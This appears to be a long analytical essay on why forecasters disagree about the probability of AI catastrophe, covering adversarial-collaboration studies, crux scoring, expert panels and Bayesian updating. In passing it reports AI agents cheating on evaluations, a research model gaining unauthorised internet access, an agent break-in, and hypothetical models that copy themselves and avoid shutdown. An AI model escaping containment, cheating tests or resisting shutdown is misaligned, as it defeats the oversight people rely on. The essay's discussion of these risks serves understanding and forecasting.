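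Some of the other changes did come out of the discussions. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after deciding that an AI might take over without wiping people out, at least at first. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. One of the five had at first overlooked that a collapse leading to extinction after 2100 could count. Another skeptic worked through Carlsmith's premises, got a probability about a hundredth of their existing forecast, and halved that forecast.

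A skeptic made the largest deliberate change, moving from one in 100 million to one in a million, or 6.6 bits. On a call, this person suggested that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. They then realized that a forecaster who expects their estimate to rise on average should raise it now, for the same reason that Nora's two possible posteriors had to average out at her prior. They made the last part of the move "with frankly very little in the way of logic". No new fact about AI prompted the change, which suggests that some very low estimates come less from a strong prior than from not having checked one belief against another.

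The medians also don't show how much estimates varied within each group. By the end, the skeptics' estimates ranged from one in a million to 2%, a spread of 14 bits. The lowest estimate among concerned participants was 2.4%, only 0.3 bits above the highest skeptic's, so the disagreement doesn't divide people neatly into two camps.

This much stubbornness may be normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. About 34% reported that a collaboration had shifted beliefs, 24% reported no shift, and about 41% gave complicated answers. One objected to the question, arguing that scientists' priors "are not relevant for science". Those scholars had often carried out new studies with their opponents, whereas the AI forecasters had no experiment to run.

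### What would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also wanted to know which future events would bring the groups' estimates closer together. With the participants, they listed about 250 possible cruxes, most of which anyone could check by 2030, and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each one, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and their probability of catastrophe if it did.

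The study scored each crux by its value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to teach them about the catastrophe. Call the crux C and the catastrophe U, and let

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the average loss, under the logarithmic score, of a forecaster who says q when the right probability is p. Then:

**value of information = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))**

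The most a question could teach anyone is whether the catastrophe happens, so the study reports each crux as a share of that maximum.

One crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could work out how to copy themselves without help, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down in the wild. Yael, a concerned participant who put the chance of catastrophe at 22.9%, thought a yes 31.5% likely. A yes would raise Yael's estimate to 30.5%, and a no would lower it to 19.4%. Blake, who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.20%, thought a yes 15% likely and would move to 0.22% after a yes or 0.196% after a no. By the formula, Yael would learn 1.4% as much from the answer as from knowing whether the catastrophe happens, and Blake about 0.01% as much.

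A skeptic with a very low estimate may be quite willing to learn and still expect their estimate to change very little. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that it will later be above 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then exceed 0.1%.

A second score, the value of discrimination, measures how much two people expect a crux to reduce their disagreement. The study defines the disagreement between estimates a and b as D(a, b) + D(b, a), which simplifies to:

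(a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b)

With base-2 logarithms, this measure equals the gap in probability multiplied by the odds gap in bits, so it combines the two ways of counting that gave such different impressions of the medians.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points | Odds gap in bits | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 7.2 | 1.64 |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 7.6 | 2.31 |
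| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 6.9 | 1.33 |

A yes would push them further apart and a no would bring them closer. To weight the two cases, the study averages Blake's and Yael's odds on the crux (using the geometric mean), which gives a 22.2% chance of a yes. The expected disagreement is then:

0.222 × 2.31 + 0.778 × 1.33 = 1.55

That is about 5% below 1.64. The expected gap is 21.7 percentage points, one point less than now. (Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48, apparently because they applied the 5% fall to the percentage points.) In odds, the expected reduction is only 0.1 bits.

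Even this small narrowing depends on using a compromise between the two forecasts of how likely a yes is. If Yael's forecast is used instead, the gap in percentage points should stay the same on average, because Yael can't expect to be wrong in a particular direction. If Blake's is used, the gap should shrink to 20.9 points.

Blake and Yael were the median pair among the 121 possible pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant, and this crux was the best the study found for bringing such pairs together. The group medians look more encouraging. A yes answer would move the median skeptic from 0.1% to 1% and leave the median concerned participant at 25%. That would narrow the gap by only 0.9 percentage points, but it would cut the odds gap by 3.3 bits, about five times as much as the eight weeks did. The median skeptic gave a yes answer a 1% chance.

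The concerned group's median stayed at 25% partly because its members interpreted a yes in opposite ways. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was arriving sooner, while others would be reassured that testers were good enough to catch it. Forecasters also disagreed about what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group's median probability of such growth was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%, with no overlap between the groups. If it happened, ten of the 22 forecasters would raise their estimate of catastrophe, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Both groups included people who would raise their estimate and people who would lower it, so this disagreement about likelihoods did not follow the division between high and low estimates. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, and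 others as a sign of how dangerous it might become.

The crux that would most widen the gap between the two groups was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares and Shah, would halve their own estimates by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median skeptic wouldn't move. For skeptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Participants probably meant that if people whose reasoning they trust had changed their minds, something important must have happened, not that they would simply copy their peers.

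Nobody knows how good people are at conditional forecasts like these, and there are signs that they aren't very good. One crux described two AI disasters within three years, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing $1 billion of damage, and the second ten times as bad. After thinking for about ten minutes, concerned participants gave a median risk of existential catastrophe of 37% if this happened. When asked to spend about an hour on the question, they gave a median of 17%, which was below their estimate without any disaster, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also often said that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates, but three of them later cited policy or the public reaction as their reason for changing them.

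The 5% is also the effect of a single crux. The study didn't test how people would respond if several of the events happened together, which could move estimates much further. People also wouldn't all picture the same event. Asked to suppose that an AI resists being switched off, a worried person may imagine it holding out against a government, while an unworried one may imagine an incident that barely meets the definition. They could respond differently to the hypothetical and still agree about a real event if they saw it.

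### Where the two groups nearly agreed

One participant suggested asking about more outcomes and longer periods, and the resulting survey showed much less disagreement. The "bad outcomes" in the table are extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10, all caused by AI.

| Event | Skeptics | Concerned | Odds gap in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
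| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% | 0.3 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (end of the study) | 0.12% | 20% | 7.7 |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 5.5 |
| Any of the bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 2.7 |
| Any of the bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 0.6 |

As the first row shows, the skeptics gave powerful AI slightly better odds this century than the concerned did, so a belief that it was far off doesn't explain why they were less worried. But they expected AI to take much longer to displace humans as the main force deciding the future. The median skeptic said this would happen in 2450, and the median concerned participant said 2045. Skeptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might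 decide against using what it had built. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, compared with 4% for the concerned.

The groups nearly agree on the total in the last row partly because the survey put very different futures under one heading. Almost all of the skeptics' 7.6% for this century comes from futures in which humanity survives, mostly ones in which life becomes miserable. Their medians for the three kinds of extinction add up to less than 0.1%, compared with about 15% for the concerned group, most of it from an AI that kills everyone on purpose. The skeptics' figures for the separate periods add up to nearly 40%, not 30%, because medians for separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the total.

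Still, the survey shows that both groups expect AI to outperform people and think it could well go badly at some point in the next thousand years. They disagree about whether it will kill everyone, and whether it will do so soon. Many of the skeptics also called their own estimates worryingly high. One saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, because both were too high.

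### Different starting points

After eight weeks, Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that much of the disagreement wasn't specifically about AI. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, that complicated processes take longer than planned, and that people respond to threats as they appear. On a call, Blake told Wesley, a concerned participant, that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory". Wesley answered that the future could go many ways, very few of which left humans alive.

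Another concerned participant, Teshi, called the skeptics' chains of steps towards extinction "default-success" reasoning and the concerned group's chains of steps towards survival "default-failure" reasoning. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would end a species that had lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would keep living safely beside something much cleverer than themselves.

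These are priors in the wide sense, and Rosenberg and colleagues didn't find out where they came from. They suggest a mixture of training, personality, social incentives and knowledge of AI, and mention that the skeptics were better at meeting deadlines and answering email.

The report on the study also gives a simpler reason for the lack of movement: the groups started with different priors, and discussion gave them little new evidence about what AI will do. This fits the results well, because the participants were well informed, the main arguments were already public, and they mostly gave each other reasoning. If sharing that reasoning removed at most 0.7 bits from a gap of 8.4, then private knowledge that people can share in conversation probably wasn't the reason the two sides disagreed.

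Rosenberg and colleagues also take the lack of movement as evidence that the disagreement extends beyond facts about AI, since people who disagree only about facts should change their minds when they learn a new one. This is harder to accept alongside the first point, because if the participants learned few new facts, the study can't show how they would have responded to them. The closest it comes to a test is the three concerned participants who reacted to the news. The one who moved furthest went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. That is a change of 1.8 bits in two months, more than twice the change in the gap between the medians.

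## Whether events since 2022 have moved the estimates

AI has progressed faster since 2022 than most forecasters expected, so it is possible to test whether new facts change people's estimates of catastrophe more than shared arguments did. If the estimates depend on evidence, they should have changed as AI progressed. Estimates that did not change may rest mainly on priors, or the people who made them may have expected the progress or never thought it had much bearing on catastrophe.

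### How the tournament's short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) found that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance.

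Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
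| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Each ratio is a Bayes factor in favour of the experts' picture of AI progress over the superforecasters'. Their product is about 65, or 6 bits, but this overstates the evidence because all four results stem from the rapid improvement of language models. If they count as a single observation, the factor is more like 2 to 4.

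The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, and this made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

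Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended current trends. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Their success gives some support to the skeptics' habit of assuming that the world changes slowly. But it is weak evidence about extinction, because a rule that predicts no change would be right every time until extinction happened.

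The Forecasting Research Institute then sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried than the others, with all correlations close to zero and none statistically significant. The accuracy scores cover many subjects besides AI, so people who are better at forecasting AI in particular might still give higher or lower estimates. So far, though, a good short-range record is little help in deciding whose p(doom) to trust. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

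### What an expert panel said in 2025 and 2026

The same institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys a fixed group of people every month or so. The respondents to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and about 1,000 members of the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the spring of 2026 the organisers repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040. Answers were given on a scale devised by Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 (technology of the decade), electricity at 8 (the century), agriculture at 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10.

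Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants (74%) stayed within one level of their first answer, but a level is a large step on this scale, so some of them may still have changed their minds a good deal. Another 15% moved more than a level up and 11% more than a level down, although they had all lived through the same news. A higher level doesn't necessarily mean more danger, since electricity reached level 8 without threatening human survival.

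The same survey asked participants to predict the longest software task that any AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. Experts and superforecasters both predicted about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Forecasters had raised their expectations but probably still underestimated the pace of progress.

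In the next wave, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute described two futures to experts, one in which progress is slow and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and one in which progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts then estimated the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

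| Deadline | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Difference in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 3.7 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2.4 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 2.4 |

Going from 2% to 10% multiplies the odds by 5.4, a difference of 2.4 bits. If rapid progress multiplies the odds of extinction by the same factor, two people who disagreed only about the speed of progress would be at most 2.4 bits apart, and that far apart only if one was certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress. That is nearly the range of the middle half of Summit attendees (2.6 bits), but less than a third of the gap between the skeptics and the concerned at the end of the 2023 study, and about a fifth of the distance from 0.01% to the Summit median.

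The event in this survey is also much less severe than extinction. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so more than seven billion would survive. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert thought extinction was a quarter as likely as a catastrophe of this kind, and the median superforecaster thought it was less than a fifth as likely. An AI that took control of the world without killing anyone wouldn't count.

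Superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of this kind of AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13% in 2022 and, according to a blogger, 2.4% in mid-2026. Their estimate rose by only 0.2 bits in four years, even though AI did something in that time that they had thought only 2.3% likely. The two samples included some different people, and encouraging news about regulation may have offset alarming news about speed. Still, if superforecasters agree with the median expert that rapid progress multiplies the odds of catastrophe by five, their estimate should probably have risen more.

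LEAP's next wave was about benefits, so it gives no newer figure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected US life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The panel thus expects rapid progress to make both the best and the worst outcomes more likely.

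### What became of the 2023 cruxes

The skeptics and the concerned said in advance how their estimates would change if certain events happened by 2030. Some of those events have since happened, or nearly happened. The table uses the group medians that Rosenberg and colleagues published for five cruxes. Each cell gives the concerned group's figure first, then the skeptics'.

| Crux | Chance by 2030 | Risk if yes | Risk if no | December 2026 |
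| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 0.12% | 23.8%, 0.10% | Yes |
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65%, 70% | 25%, 0.12% | 16%, 0.12% | Unclear |
| AI out-forecasts a team of ten superforecasters | 33%, 19% | 26%, 0.20% | 21%, 0.10% | About level |
| Developers disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 30%, 5% | 30%, 0.20% | 17.8%, 0.12% | Arguable |
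| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 1% | 22.8%, 0.10% | Open |

The clearest case is the mathematics question, which was whether AI would find the key parts of a solution to the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026 mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists, with the help of AI. Both groups had thought such a result unlikely even by 2030, and the concerned had considered it less likely than the skeptics did.

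By both groups' own figures, the proof should barely change their estimates. It would put the concerned at 20% and the skeptics at 0.12%, the same as their medians at the end of the study. Compared with a "no", a "yes" lowers the concerned group's odds by 0.3 bits and raises the skeptics' by about the same amount. Someone whose p(doom) didn't change in November 2026 may therefore have been responding as they said in 2023 they would, rather than ignoring the news.

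The question of whether AI can match the best human forecasters is close to being answered. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. A year earlier, the professionals led by 20 points. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. A "yes" would roughly double the skeptics' estimated probability of catastrophe compared with a "no", but only to 0.2%.

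Coding is harder to judge because AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, but the question requires long programs that are reliably free of bugs. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed about 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The skeptics wouldn't change their estimate whether or not AI met the coding requirement.

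The replication question, which the study found best at bringing the two sides together, is still open. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI agents can get into systems where they don't belong, but no evaluator appears to have concluded that a model has all three of the abilities listed. Even a clear "yes" might not move people by a predictable amount. Rosenberg and colleagues asked almost the same question twice, and the median skeptic said a "yes" would put their estimate at 0.25% when participants spent about ten minutes on it, but at 1% when they spent about an hour. Those answers are 2 bits apart, which is more than any event in the table except replication would move either group.

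The most informative question for skeptics was whether the median superforecaster would put AI-caused extinction at 5% or more by 2030. A median that high looks far off, since the 2.4% estimate from mid-2026 is for a much broader event than extinction.

Rosenberg and colleagues planned to compare the forecasts with events in 2030. Nobody appears to have published an interim score or asked the 22 participants whether their estimates have changed as they predicted. Asking them now about the mathematics question would be an easy way to test whether people follow their own conditional forecasts.

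### Three findings from autumn 2026

In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Someone who fears that AI will improve itself faster than people can respond could see this as the start of that process. Someone less worried could answer that well-specified tasks are the easy part of research, and that an outside evaluator detected and reported the change.

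Both sides might accept the finding as evidence of rapid progress and still react differently. In LEAP's survey on catastrophe, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a tenth of humanity died.

The survey's figures also limit how much such news should change an estimate of catastrophe. Someone might accept the median expert's estimates, 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is not, and consider only those two futures. If METR's report doubled their probability of rapid progress from 30% to 60%, their estimate of catastrophe by 2100 would rise from 4.4% to 6.8%, a change of 0.7 bits.

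OpenAI's pause in September more easily supports opposing views. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. This response fits the view of Barnett and colleagues that developers see faults in weaker systems and fix them. The incident also fits the fear that containment will fail at a bad moment, since it had just failed at one of the best-resourced AI companies.

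The two readings are based on different parts of the same event. If one person thinks the escape is twice as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not, and another thinks the prompt response is half as likely, their Bayes factors are 2 and 1/2, and the incident would push them 2 bits further apart.

The pause also shows that a crux can be hard to settle. Under the 2023 question about disabling a power-seeking AI, a model counts if it autonomously got around limits on its activities. Whether OpenAI's model did so depends on how it gained access, and a temporary pause may or may not amount to disabling it. The concerned group's median estimate would be 30% after a "yes" and 17.8% after a "no", so a "yes" would leave them with about twice the odds that a "no" would.

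In December the security start-up Gray Swan published cheating rates for AI agents in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. An optimist can cite the lowest rates as proof that developers know how to make cheating rare. A pessimist can reply that companies have still released models that cheat in most runs, and that a model able to recognise a test would also have a low rate.

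I think the optimist has the stronger case on ordinary cheating, because a rate of 0.8% across many scenarios is hard to explain without some real improvement. But the result is much weaker evidence about whether a far more capable system would behave well when it had something to gain by not doing so.

### When people should expect to change their minds

Whether an event should change someone's estimate depends on what they expected. Carlsmith's 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* describes people who became much more worried after using GPT-4. That makes sense if the model surprised them, but less sense if they already expected AI to get much better, because they could have taken the improvement into account beforehand.

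The underlying rule, which Nora's two possible posteriors also had to obey, is that today's credence must equal the average of the credences a person expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. For a catastrophe C and any piece of news E:

P(C) = P(C|E) P(E) + P(C|not E) P(not E)

The rule limits how likely a large rise can be. Suppose someone's credence is p, and they think there is a probability q that it will later be at least k times as high. Those cases alone contribute at least q × k × p to the average, which must equal p, so q can't be more than 1/k. As Carlsmith puts it, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence will double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. Someone at 1% who expects to be at 5% after seeing the AI of 2030 should raise their estimate now.

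The rule applies to averages, so the direction of a change can still be predictable. Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2040 and, if it arrives, a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk today is 0.8 × 5% = 4%. AGI will most likely arrive, and the estimate will then rise to 5%, before falling to zero if all goes well. There is a 20% chance that AGI won't arrive and the estimate will drop to zero. The rise if AGI arrives is four times as likely as the fall if it doesn't, but only a quarter as large, so the average change is zero.

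Carlsmith thinks people break the rule because their gut feelings lag behind their stated beliefs. In April 2023 he read a paper about 25 artificial agents living in a simulated town, and felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. Yet a year earlier he would have said that somebody was very likely to build such a simulated town. A rational estimate can barely change when someone sees what they were already nearly certain they would see.

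This makes stable estimates harder to interpret. Somebody who predicted fast progress and a high risk in 2022 should not have become much more worried when the progress came. But somebody who had given Olympiad gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance had a reason to reconsider any part of their p(doom) that depended on slow AI progress. Carlsmith adds that people who think catastrophe unlikely should generally expect their worry to fade as evidence arrives. If they grow more worried year after year, something is probably wrong with how they are estimating. He says it is better to admit the mistake than to defend an old figure for the sake of consistency.

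### Who has changed their estimate

Carlsmith's estimate rose from 5% in 2021 to above 10% in May 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so the models that alarmed the public can't explain that rise. LeCun's view seems not to have changed, since he was still not worried about extinction in October 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. Most clear cases of people lowering their estimates are anonymous, such as the concerned participant who went from 60% to 30% in 2023. People who change their minds are more likely to write about it than people who don't, so published examples probably exaggerate how often views change.

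People change their minds more readily about claims they can check. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. By August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a forecasting contest, and he said they were close to human performance. The contest rankings mostly settled that question within a year, but no comparable rankings exist for estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe.

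The blogger who cited the superforecasters' 2.4% explained in unusual detail how his p(doom) changed. In 2025 he went through 11 claims that would each imply safety if true, such as that AGI isn't coming soon or that misaligned AI would spare people. Combining his doubts about them gave a 37.5% chance of doom. That seemed far too high to him, so he lowered it to 3.38% because earlier prophecies of the end had failed, superforecasters were much less worried, and insiders at AI companies and in government weren't sounding the alarm.

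A year later his headline figure was 17.42%. His model's own answer had risen only from 37.5% to 42.22%. Some of the news had even reassured him. He took the recent incidents as a sign that dangers would emerge gradually and that people would notice them, so he became more optimistic about stopping a rogue AI. What changed most was how he treated the model. He dropped the arguments from failed prophecies and silent insiders, and cut the weight he gave superforecasters from 80% to 60%. Their median for a catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%, so the new estimate was:

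0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

If he had used this method but left the model's answer at 37.5%, he would have got 15.5%. In log odds, the changes to the method account for 2.4 bits of the rise and the changes to the model for 0.2.

He trusted superforecasters less partly because they had badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. That is a fair reason to doubt their forecasts of AI's capabilities, but a weaker reason to doubt their estimates of catastrophe, because the tournament found no link between short-range accuracy and long-range risk estimates.

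He calls the 60% largely arbitrary and notes that he could have combined the figures on a logarithmic scale. With the same weights, averaging the logarithms of the odds gives about 5%. The choice of averaging method therefore changes his estimate by 2 bits, about ten times as much as everything he learned about AI that year changed it.

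## Whether missing knowledge, limited reasoning or trust explains the gap

People's estimates could remain different for reasons other than differing priors. Those with low estimates may not know the main arguments, people on both sides may not have thought them through, or each side may trust only its own experts. These explanations could all be true at once, but each predicts something that differing priors don't, so researchers can check them one at a time.

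### What AI experts know about AI safety

If missing knowledge keeps estimates low, people who know the arguments should be more worried than people who don't, and learning the arguments should close the gap. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Of the 111 who answered, 66% were academics, 16% came from industry and 9% from AI safety research. Field asked how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, but didn't ask for their p(doom).

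| Safety term | Meaning | Know it well or fairly well | Have never heard of it or only heard of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI to pursue human values and interests | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI that becomes more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying in existence | 21% | 63% |
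| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

People who knew these terms tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that doubts about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

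The link is weak, though. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so knowledge of the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Even that correlation may be due to the safety researchers, who numbered about ten at most. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. These averages imply a correlation of about −0.42 between being a safety researcher and calling the risks overstated. If the correlation between being a safety researcher and knowing the term is 0.55, which is plausible for people who work on the subject, multiplying the two gives −0.23, the same as the observed correlation. The safety researchers could then account for the whole link, even if knowing the term made no difference to how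 worried the other experts were.

Someone can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half the respondents (51%) agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence. The safety researchers had gaps in their knowledge too, and knew less about the harder machine learning concepts than the others did.

Worry might lead people to study AI safety, rather than study leading them to worry. An experiment can separate the two, and Field ran a small one that gave each person one of four short texts at random. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. None had a significant effect. But only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, and the reading took less than five minutes, so the experiment could have detected only a large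 effect. Some readers explained why they weren't persuaded, and one complained that their text extended trend lines the way Kurzweil does. That person had understood the argument and rejected it, so teaching them more terms might not have persuaded them.

### An audience at Harvard

A public event in March 2026 had a clearer effect. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares made the case for 13 minutes, and Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected beforehand. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered the survey both before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded.

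| How much they already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The missing-knowledge explanation predicts this pattern, because an argument should have most effect on people who haven't heard it. For someone who starts at 50%, a rise of 12 points is 0.7 bits of evidence. The estimates from before the talk fit this explanation less well, because people who knew little gave roughly the same estimates as people who knew a lot. After the talk, people who had known more tended to give lower estimates than those who had known little.

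However, the audience had chosen to attend. Before Soares spoke, their median answer was already between 40% and 60%, while the 1,321 AI researchers in the 2023 survey from which he and Kestin adapted their question gave a median of 5%. People who knew little about the subject and weren't worried probably didn't come, which would hide any link between ignorance and low estimates in the wider public. Some attendees may also have felt they ought to report being persuaded, and Soares was helping to measure the effect of his own talk. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, which is too few to show that experts in general would become less worried.

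Learning more doesn't always raise people's estimates. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, an AI-written summary, describes a survey of about 570 people. Participants were slightly more likely to raise their estimates than lower them after seeing only the arguments for AI risk, but more likely to lower them when counterarguments were included.

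Missing knowledge is least able to explain why people who have heard both sides still disagree. In the 2023 study, each group could state the other's case, but the gap between their medians shrank by only 0.7 bits. Koçak and colleagues compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from the Lex Fridman interviews and classified 82% as contradictory. The speakers rarely contradicted each other about current facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agreed about the present state of the technology but disagreed about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

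This method can miss ignorance, because a speaker who has never heard of a fact will not mention it, let alone contradict it. Still, a missing fact is unlikely to explain a disagreement between two people who have argued about AI in public for years, though it better explains the views of someone who has just heard of the subject.

### Forecasts that nobody will check

According to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the lack of movement in forecasts during the 2022 tournament would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians carefully weighing weak evidence about the distant future. It is less puzzling if they had limited reasoning ability and looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially when there was little risk of embarrassment. That risk is lower for a forecast about 2100 than for one about next year, because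 hardly anyone making forecasts today expects to have to answer for the distant one.

If this is right, forecasts should become more extreme as the chance of being proved wrong recedes. Differing priors don't predict that. Karger and colleagues report two findings in support:

- Strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run.
- They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

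Differing priors could also explain the first finding. Someone might expect ordinary progress until 2030 and still think that superhuman AI, whenever it arrives, will probably kill everyone. That person's short-term forecasts would be moderate and their long-term ones extreme, whether or not anyone was going to check them. A better test would ask everyone the same short-term questions and tell only half of them that their answers would be scored.

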